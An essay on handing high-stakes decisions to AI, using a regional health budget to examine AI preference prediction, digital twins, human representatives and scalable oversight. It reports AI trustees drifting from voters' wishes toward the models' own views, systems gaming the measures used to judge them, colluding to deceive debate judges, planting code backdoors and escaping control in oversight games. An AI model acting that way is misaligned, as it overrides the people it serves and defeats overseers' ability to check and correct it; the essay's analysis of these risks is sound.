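*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions, which is the outcome that proponents of the first view most want to avoid. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. It gives three reasons. Developers can deliberately try to make AI virtuous, whereas evolution was not directed at making people virtuous. AI systems could also become far better at solving hard problems, and they could decide quickly enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

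The systems should be "reflective", meaning they weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a terrible mistake to make AI follow today's values forever, because nearly every past society did things that now seem appalling, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

The essay compares three possible futures. In the best, AI systems discover the correct moral values, if there are any, and act on them. In the second, they act on a compromise, like a parliament whose seats reflect the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up caring only about total happiness, that view would get half the seats. In the third, no particular moral view guides decisions, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. The essay guesses that each future has less than a tenth of the value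 of the one before, which would make the third worth less than 1% of the best. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, and someone who thinks human politics is better at correcting its mistakes would choose very different numbers.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand over power to AI systems yet. People would first need strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. The systems would have to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want and much more intelligent than people. They would also need a record of good decisions in less important work, such as running a company.

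The essay answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital and that human voters might neglect them on a vast scale. It suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of space. The essay also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions, and it treats representative democracy as already a kind of handoff. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, which is the difference Dahl cared about.

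In the essay, most of the moral weight lies with enormous numbers of digital minds in the distant future. A system that pursued the greatest good across the universe might treat one pregnant woman in a small town fairly, but it would have no special reason to put her first.

### Authority as a service

Many people would prefer to let AI advise while humans keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a human reviewer gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree about 41 decisions, and a reviewer who overruled the system every time would reverse 38 good decisions to correct three bad ones. The veto would be worthwhile only if each mistake it corrected were about 13 times as harmful as each one it caused.

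The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) fits this argument well. Raz sees authority as a service to the people who obey it. An authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by following her own judgement. A walker caught in a storm has reason to get down the mountain alive. If her guide knows the way and she doesn't, she should follow him even if she doesn't understand his route, and without rethinking every turn, because rethinking them would lose her the benefit of having a guide.

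Raz later added that deciding the question correctly must matter more than deciding it for oneself. The order in which a hospital performs operations probably meets this condition. It is less clear that a region's choice between safer births and better stroke care does.

Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but points out that people must still be able to judge the authority's record. The 95 in the chess-style example has to be based on evidence. To know whether the health-budget system is doing well, people need some idea of what would have happened without it. They might compare the region with a neighbour that still plans by hand, but they lose that comparison if the neighbour adopts the system too. A very capable system could also learn to influence the measurements people use to judge it.

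Raz's account therefore gives the second view less support than it needs. The walker should stop following her guide if he keeps leading people over cliffs, but somebody has to track how often he does. If a system's authority depends on a good record, people outside the system must be able to check that record and speak up when it gets worse. An ombudsman or a patients' guardian would do this as part of their role.

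### If the values are wrong

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the essay, warning that whoever controls the AI systems could rewrite their values after the handover and so capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems controlled by states or huge companies presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that the argument covers only virtuous ones. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous systems to win people's trust and change them later. The reader's argument is stronger, because good values at the time of the handover don't protect against later changes. The essay suggests an international project to build the systems, or a rule that models from several companies must agree on a plan. Both would make a takeover harder, but companies or governments could still arrange one together.

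Another reader posted a critique in which an AI system argued that nobody could verify an AI's moral judgement because philosophers don't agree on the right answers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. That would show skill in argument, but a system can argue well and still have bad values.

A third reader asked why an AI system that shared human values would adopt a different morality, and whether it would be misaligned if it did. The essay's answer would presumably be that developers should align AI with the search for what is right, not with people's present opinions. This makes mistakes very hard to recognise. Suppose the budget system concludes, after long reflection, that animals matter much more than people think, and stops paying for medicines that companies test on animals. The residents could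 not tell from this decision whether the system had found a moral truth that they are too prejudiced to accept or its values had gone badly wrong.

The essay says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. This right helps only if people know when to use it. They would want to use it when they strongly disagreed with the system, but by the argument against a human veto, the system is probably right in those cases. They would also need the system's cooperation, and enough people who still knew how to do its work. The AI-written critique goes further and calls reversibility illusory once AI systems control the infrastructure.

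Bentham's Bulldog has a fair answer to some of this, which is that human rule can also lock in terrible values. People have sometimes kept harmful institutions for centuries, but those who lived under them could often recognise the harm, organise and eventually change the institutions. If the system's values were wrong, the woman in the health-budget case would have nobody to appeal to, because she would have given up her advocate on the assumption that they were right. By the AI Security Institute's account, the essay's first condition was far from being met in November 2026.

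Even a system with excellent values would have to find out what the person it represents wants. One of the newsletter's readers doubted that it could, arguing that the necessary information about people's values doesn't exist. This reader had voted for Brexit, and the reasons other people kept giving for that vote were always wrong.

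## Can anyone know what people would want?

Close relatives guess wrong too, not just strangers like the ones the Brexit voter complained about. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask her family what she would have chosen. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often families get this right, and have recently run similar tests on AI systems. Any representative has to guess when it can't ask the person directly, and nobody could ask the pregnant woman about 5,000 decisions a day.

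### How well relatives predict

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies of 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or had discussed her wishes with them.

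Newer reviews have found similar results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found that agreement ranged from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. Some of those studies found that talking about the patient's wishes helped, while others found it didn't. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, so some families may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

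Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives know what patients want. A separate study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a standard drug or no treatment. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. When the choice was between the drug and joining a clinical trial, the surrogates' accuracy fell to 74%. Always guessing that the patient would refuse the trial would have been right 78.5% of the time.

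Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, deliberately tried something like the stranger's method. They predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. This rule used no information about her as a person, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. The researchers suspect that both did well because the scenarios involved familiar situations such as comas and resuscitation.

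Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurate any predictor can be.

### AI systems that predict patients' choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographics alone, one on the kind of data found in medical records, and one on more detailed information about the person's preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, about the same as relatives in other studies. All three models, including the one trained only on demographics, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

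Language models can also learn from a patient's earlier choices. Two studies tested this on simulated patients, which the researchers generated from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 28 choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It got about 70% right, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 study of kidney transplants, GPT-4 reached 80% after seeing five earlier choices. The kidney study generated its patients with a statistical model that may well be more consistent than a person.

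Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more ambitious design. They would train a language model on one person's own records, such as interviews, emails and health data, to create a sort of psychological twin. They concede that nobody could be certain that its prediction was right, because the patient can no longer answer. They would test its predictions on healthy people in imagined scenarios, as researchers have tested relatives' predictions.

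*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that if someone's emails show what she wanted, her family and doctors can read them, and if the emails don't show this, the model has no personal evidence to use. An example from Earp and colleagues partly answers this. The model might find an old email in which a man, upset by the stroke of a friend's father, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Few families would search thousands of messages for that, but a good search tool could also find the email and leave the family to decide what it meant.

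A person may also have no settled preference to find, because some people only work out what they think when asked. That is a reason to involve the person while she can still answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train a prototype AI system to speak for them if they lost capacity. A healthy adult could keep training and correcting such a system for as long as she used it.

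### Language models that imitate particular people

Outside medicine, researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model that answers as a particular person. Some early results looked very good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that built agents from interviews and measured their accuracy against how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so a score of 1 means that an agent predicts a person's answers as well as she repeats them herself. The interview-based agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, while agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The interview-based agents scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money.

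Another set of twins drew on more than 500 answers per person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the human benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of twin a much harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article. They scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's. If a participant answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833.

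| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The participants had spent almost two and a half hours answering questions, but twins built from all their answers were almost no more accurate than twins built only from facts such as age, income and political party. The full twins did better on correlation, which measures whether people who scored higher than others also had twins that scored higher. Still, their correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes, showed ideological bias and behaved more rationally than people do.

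Digital twins are least reliable for unusual people. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) found that twins did best on questions that most people answer alike and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models read people's Facebook posts and complete a 60-question personality test as those people would. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave answers close to the average. Reading more posts didn't reliably help.

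Those four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, and newer ones may do better. But Jia and Sharma found that the pattern of human answers mattered more than the choice of model, so better models may not solve the whole problem.

High average accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose 90% of pregnant women in the region would accept a 50-minute drive to a better-equipped hospital, and 10% would not, perhaps because they have no car or had a very fast labour last time. A model that predicts "accept" for everyone is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every woman who would refuse, and those women most need a representative.

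### Delegates and trustees

A delegate only has to predict what someone would say, while a trustee must judge what would be good for that person. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using four language models and 100 invented American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The comparison covered ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccinating schoolchildren.

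As a delegate, a model read a voter's biography and predicted her vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off she would be after a "yes" and after a "no". In one version, the model gave each vote a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores like this:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee chose the vote with the higher total.

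Suppose the scores for "yes" rise from 40 to 90 in steps of ten, while "no" scores 60 throughout. If α is 1, "yes" wins 390 to 360. If α is 0.5, "no" wins about 118 to 97. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide how much the voter's future should count, and different voters might reasonably choose different values.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy. On the contested policies, models acting as trustees moved towards their own views when they gave most weight to the long term. GPT-4o voted in line with its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet did so 57% and 72% of the time. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

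The models' views leaned liberal, so switching from delegate to trustee mostly changed the votes cast for conservatives. On contested policies, votes cast for Republicans matched the model's view 19% of the time when it acted as a delegate and nearly 62% when it acted as a trustee. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes cast for people earning under $50,000 also changed much more than votes cast for those earning over $100,000.

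On the policies with expert agreement, the trustees mostly moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit of a trustee, which has to be weighed against its bias. But on all five of these policies, the models' own positions already agreed with the experts. The trustees may therefore have been voting for the model's own position in both cases.

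The voters were also invented, so the experiment can't show whether a trustee would serve anyone's real interests. All four models are now old. Even so, the pattern is a serious warning for the health-budget case. If an AI trustee thinks that large hospitals are better, it may conclude that closing small wards is in the long-term interest of almost every patient, including those who would strongly disagree.

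### The council that speaks for ants

All these tests involve options that people can understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers what happens when they can't. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he uses an analogy. He supposes that ants had made humans serve their interests, and writes short memoirs in the voices of those humans.

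In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study the world. When a disease kills whole colonies, they don't know what to do. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies. In another memoir, humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. A rule that a health authority may use only plans its staff can follow has the same kind of drawback.

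The last memoir removes that restriction. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. The council gave up asking the ants long ago, and its members now interpret the ants' behaviour and the little they can communicate, though they disagree about how to do it. They have decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop at high speed, and engineers are now building the spaceship.

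The Council is well-meaning and far more intelligent than the ants, but Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature, and the Council might learn nothing from its wishes about the ants that exist. The Council could give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but it would then be following its own idea of what is good for them.

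Conitzer assumes that the gap between AI and people will be as wide as that between people and ants. He considers the possibility that AI will end up only somewhat ahead, but sees little reason to be confident of it. In that case, people could still give useful opinions with a lot of effort and help. The analogy also leaves out people's ability to learn new concepts and to complain when an explanation makes no sense.

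Another reason it fits the maternity ward badly is that the pregnant woman can picture a 50-minute drive in labour, even though she can't follow why the ward closed. As long as people can picture the consequences of an AI system's decisions, a representative can ask them which consequences they prefer. Conitzer's problem arises when people can neither follow the reasons for a decision nor picture its consequences.

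### Options that nobody can picture

Researchers could score the predictions of relatives and AI systems only because they could compare each one with a real person's answer. For an option that no one can conceive, there is no answer to compare, and no similar people have already chosen. So 70% or 80% accuracy on familiar choices is very weak evidence that relatives or AI systems could predict choices like these.

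A study of 14 pairs of patients and surrogates, included in the review by Clayton and colleagues, suggests that surrogates predict a patient's wishes better when they can picture the outcome. All the surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted the patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The sample is too small to prove much, but nobody could make such a video for an outcome beyond human understanding.

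Explaining an option to people before asking whether they want it can change who they are. A devout villager in 1700 would have to learn about genes, laboratories and fertilisation outside the body before she could say whether she wanted doctors to test her embryos for an inherited disease. She might come to see the disease as a fault to prevent if a doctor taught her, but be horrified by what happens to the rejected embryos if a priest taught her the same facts. Both versions of her would be well informed, and nothing about her before she was taught settles which one's answer should count as hers.

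The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should follow people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time to reflect. This is common sense when a person lacks only one fact and learning it would change nothing else about her. For example, if she asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, she would want box B if she knew.

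The main difficulty is that larger extrapolations may have no single correct result. What someone would want after learning a great deal could depend on what she learned first, who taught her and which of her present values she gave up. An AI system would have to choose among these paths, and could easily do so according to its own values without anyone noticing, much as the trustees drifted towards their models' views.

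Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. His full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI act mainly where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. This is a sensible safeguard, but the AI would still decide which versions of people to consider, and no person could check its report that those versions agreed.

### Interests that people can state in advance

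People can predict some of their wishes without knowing what the options will be. Almost anyone, however much they learned, would still want to stay alive and healthy, have enough to eat and not be locked up without good reason. That includes the doctor's pupil and the priest's pupil, who disagree about embryos. The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that security, subsistence and some liberties come before other rights, because people need them to enjoy any right.

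A region could therefore write limits on outcomes into the health system's instructions. Every resident would get emergency care within a certain time, no plan could knowingly raise the death rate of any town above a fixed level, and nobody would receive treatment they had refused. Residents don't have to understand a plan to set these limits, and a representative doesn't have to guess anyone's deeper wishes to notice when the system breaks one of the limits. Competent adults should be able to give up a protection meant for them, as a Jehovah's Witness does when he refuses blood.

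Limits like these settle much less than a good representative would. If the region sets the longest drive to a maternity ward at 60 minutes, the ward can close even if that leaves people with a 50-minute drive. The limits also don't determine whether leftover money should go to midwives or a stroke unit. They can conflict, as when an epidemic forces a choice between health and liberty. A badly written limit could also produce something like the anteater farms. For example, a system that must keep death rates low in every town might move its sickest patients to another region.

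Conitzer raises a further problem in a memoir about humans who treat the Ant Hill as sacred. They use other planets to protect the ants from disease, volcanoes and meteorites, but they are forbidden to alter an ant hill. The ants are very safe, but they can never leave Earth, even if they would have liked to. A fixed definition of health could likewise rule out a treatment that people would welcome once they saw what it did.

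The ants could not change the definition of an ant hill, but the region's residents could vote on their limits every few years, after living with the results. They could also let volunteers try something new before the system offered it to everyone else.

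## Checking a representative whose work you cannot judge

A representative who knew exactly what people wanted might still be careless or working for somebody else. People normally find this out by looking at the work. A judge can read a guardian's accounts, for example, although American courts often don't. The pregnant woman in the health-budget case couldn't check an AI agent's analysis of the budget this way. But people already depend on some representatives whose work they can't see or follow, and courts and regulators have found ways to keep those representatives more or less honest.

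### Lawyers who argue over secret evidence

In some British cases, the government relies on evidence that it says would damage national security if the other side saw it. Under a closed material procedure, the judge considers this evidence at a hearing that the other side and its lawyers can't attend. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, attends instead, reads the evidence and argues for the excluded person's interests. The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended the procedure to ordinary civil claims in the higher courts, such as claims for damages against the intelligence agencies.

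A hearing may exclude people who are able to speak for themselves. In September 2026, a tribunal heard claims by Apple and several campaign groups about the government's power to make companies assist with surveillance. The judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) record that the campaign groups had to leave for one part of the hearing, and that both Apple and the groups had to leave for another. A barrister working for the tribunal, in a role much like a special advocate's, argued for whoever was absent.

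Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the first five years of the 2013 Act in the UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). The Attorney General appoints the advocate, who can talk freely to the excluded person until the government hands over the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to message the person, and the government can read the proposed message and object. The person can still write to the advocate, who may acknowledge the letter but needs permission to answer it. If there are two advocates, one sometimes delays reading the evidence to keep talking to the person.

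The advocate first tries to get as much disclosed as possible. She lists the passages she thinks the government could safely release, the two sides negotiate, and the judge decides any they can't agree on. If a passage has to stay secret, the judge must consider ordering a gist, which is a summary without the damaging details. A gist might tell a man that the government believes he met a bomb-maker abroad in March 2019, without revealing who reported it. The man can then respond, for example by showing that he was in hospital that month.

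The duty to disclose is strongest when the government severely restricts someone's freedom. Under the 2009 ruling *AF (No. 3)*, the government must tell that person enough about the allegations for them to give effective instructions, even if this harms national security. If the government won't disclose that much, it has to stop relying on the evidence and may have to concede the case. Courts have commonly held that this minimum doesn't apply when the excluded person is suing.

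The client can't judge how well his advocate argues, and she doesn't take instructions from him. The judge can assess her arguments, because he sees the same evidence and understands it. The client's main protection is a say in who represents him. *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (Chamberlain, 2026) recounts that some terrorism suspects in the early 2000s refused to deal with their advocates, because the law officers who appointed them also advised the ministers who had locked the suspects up. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2005 that excluded people nominate their own advocate from a list, and almost all of them now do.

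Chamberlain thinks this choice is necessary but not enough, and the case before him shows why. A Guantánamo detainee is suing over the alleged complicity of MI5 and MI6 in his torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had kept secret files from a similar case and used them to argue for wider disclosure, and in December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour. The office that supports special advocates and the lawyers on the other side both belong to the Government Legal Department. In January the department removed files from Toney, though she had asked to keep them until the next hearing. According to Matrix Chambers, Chamberlain found that lawyers at MI6 gave the instruction to remove them, but declined to conclude that they had an improper purpose.

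Ouseley concluded that the procedure was broadly working as Parliament intended and had helped both sides. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, for example, won an appeal that it would probably have lost if the judges had been unable to consider the secret evidence. But many damages claims ended in settlement, often after the advocates had seen the evidence and before any of it became public. The client then has to accept or refuse an offer while the only person on his side who knows the strength of his case can't freely tell him. Ouseley recommended letting advocates take part in settlement talks. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) rejected this, arguing that the advocates would have little to contribute and might put secrets at risk.

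UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that 25 of the advocates, including 16 senior barristers, had already told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government fixed the defects in the system they worked under. Outsiders could learn from this that something was wrong without seeing any secret evidence.

This arrangement would help the woman if the budget system's reasoning were secret but humans could follow it. A special advocate could read it, and a judge could decide who was right. The judge can't do that if no human can follow the reasoning. A gist would still help her check facts. For example, if it included the system's forecast of 300 births a year in her town, she could find out that there were 400.

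### Advocates for electricity customers

State commissions in the United States decide what many electricity companies may charge. In these proceedings, called rate cases, a company presents its costs and asks for a return on its shareholders' money. The National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains that states created consumer advocates because individual customers couldn't realistically take part in such complex proceedings.

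Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, counted 33 states that had set up a publicly funded consumer advocate since the early 1970s. The average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million in 2009. These offices can see everything a company files, call their own experts and appeal to the courts. In Illinois in 2006, the Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method to argue that a company's request for an 11% return was too high. The commission allowed 10.045%, less than its own staff had recommended.

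Fremeth and colleagues then checked whether advocates made a difference overall, using 1,349 rate cases involving 186 companies between 1980 and 2007. Allowed returns averaged 13.5%, and commissions in states with an advocate allowed 0.45 percentage points less. For a typical company in 2007, this meant $7.9 million less operating income a year, or $6.12 off a household's annual bill. Companies in these states were also 14 percentage points less likely to face a rate case in any given year, perhaps because they expected opposition and kept their costs down.

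States with an advocate might have favoured households anyway. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions had more influence than rising fuel costs on which states created one. Fremeth and colleagues control for lasting differences between states. A further test tries to control for differences that change over time by using the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states had an advocate. It gives a larger effect, of 0.83 points, but works only if whatever led a state to create an ombudsman had no separate effect on electricity prices, which is debatable.

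A larger saving, about $42 a year per household, came from shifting costs from households to business customers. This estimate is less certain because it depends on just three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007.

Few households could have judged the expert evidence in these cases, and nobody would notice saving $6 a year. Researchers could measure the advocates' effect because electricity has a price and some states had no advocate. A region could test AI agents in a similar way by giving them to half its towns, chosen at random, and comparing ambulance times and serious complications between the two halves after two years.

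The region would have to watch for gains that one town makes at another's expense, like the households' $42. Suppose 25 towns have agents and 25 don't. The agents save five maternity wards, and the budget system closes five in the other towns instead. The towns with agents end up ten wards ahead of the others, but the region has the same number of wards as it would have had without agents.

### Representatives of people who are not yet ill

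Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. When an American company goes bankrupt because of asbestos claims, it can set up a trust to pay victims, and the court can bar them from suing the company itself. These victims include people who have not yet fallen ill, most of whom don't know they ever will. Since 1994, federal law has required the court to appoint a legal representative for these future victims.

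The representative has to protect future victims from present ones as well as from the company. At least 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan, but future claimants have no vote, and money paid to present victims isn't available to later ones. For example, the trust set up by the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville began paying claims in full in 1988 and ran short of money within about two years. After a reorganisation in 1995, it paid 10% of a claim's value. Manville's future victims had a representative, but the shortfall doesn't show that he was disloyal, because the main problem was that far more people claimed than anyone had forecast.

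Future claimants can't judge the bargain when their representative makes it, and may learn the result only decades later. Courts therefore have to look closely at the representative's independence. The bankrupt company usually proposes a candidate, often after talks with the present claimants' lawyers, and the representative's fees come out of its funds. The same few people serve in case after case, and a representative who wants another appointment has a reason not to be too difficult.

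The US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, has objected to several candidates since 2018, arguing that companies shouldn't in effect choose the person they have to bargain with. Companies reply that few people have the necessary experience, and that they too need a credible representative, because future victims might otherwise persuade a court that the plan doesn't bind them.

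In the 2022 bankruptcy case of Imerys Talc America, a federal appeals court held that a representative of future claimants must be independent of the company and other parties, give the claimants undivided loyalty and be able to argue effectively for them. The court still upheld the appointment of a lawyer whose firm represented some of the company's insurers in a separate asbestos dispute.

The woman could ask who chose her AI agent and who pays for it, since anyone can understand why these things matter with a representative. If the health authority chose the supplier and decided whether to renew its contract, the supplier would have a reason to build an agent that rarely caused trouble.

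### Weaker judges and stronger AI

A judge in a closed hearing and the members of an electricity commission can follow the arguments they hear. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor can't follow so easily. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists methods that include having AI systems debate each other and having a system criticise its own work. The paper's title refers to a further obstacle, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

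In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

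These judges mainly lacked information. They could have answered the questions if they had read the stories, so the experiment is more like a closed hearing than a superhuman budget. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges answered more accurately with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed.

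Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the ability gap grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated the models using Elo, the chess rating system. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about 9% of the available points.

They also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps has a 90% chance of success, all four will succeed only 66% of the time. The table gives their estimates of the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer.

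| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate did best partly because stronger debaters weren't much better at misleading the judge, and stronger judges were better at finding the truth. But the experiment assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The models are old and the games are simple, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between the games are more informative,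 since they suggest that some tasks are much harder to oversee than others at the same gap in ability.

A debate between the authority's system and the woman's agent would work best on a question whose answer she could recognise, such as whether the ward's night shift needs an anaesthetist. If the dispute depended on two forecasts she couldn't follow, she might choose whichever sounded more convincing.

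### When people can trust a proof they haven't read

People can rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, as they can with the Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

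People can trust the result because they need to understand only a small part of it. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly ½. Lean can express this in a few lines, and mathematicians can check that those lines and the definitions behind them mean what they should. A fairly small program then checks every step of the proof and can list any assumptions the proof depends on. Other people can repeat the check with different software.

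"This budget serves you well" is also short, but there is no agreed formal definition of "well". The region could write one, perhaps a formula that adds up years of healthy life and subtracts something for long journeys. A computer might then prove that no other budget scores higher, but people would still disagree about how much a long journey should count.

The claim also depends on facts about the world. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which here would include forecasts of how many babies will be born and how many midwives will resign. If those forecasts are wrong, the plan can be bad for her even if the proof is valid.

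A computer can check some narrower claims about the budget, such as that the plan costs no more than £2 billion, or that on a given map every resident lives within 60 minutes of a maternity ward. The region could also require the agent's supplier to prove that it runs the same software for every town. These checks would catch some broken promises without anyone having to trust the agent, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had made a good bargain for her.

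### Trusting an agent because you helped to build it

The woman might trust her agent because she helped build it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, July 2026) tested how reliable this kind of trust is. Twelve people in Britain helped create agents that would speak for them about household energy. The language model GPT-5 first wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, each participant corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own in three imagined situations. If the answers differed too much, they refined the description and tried again.

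Each participant and agent then separately answered questions about five new situations. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They hadn't seen how their answers compared with their agent's. Some agents took the participant's side on almost everything and others on almost nothing. The agents never chose "neither", though the participants sometimes did. When an agent and its participant took opposite sides on slowing the charging of electric cars when there was little renewable power, the agent was always in favour and the participant against.

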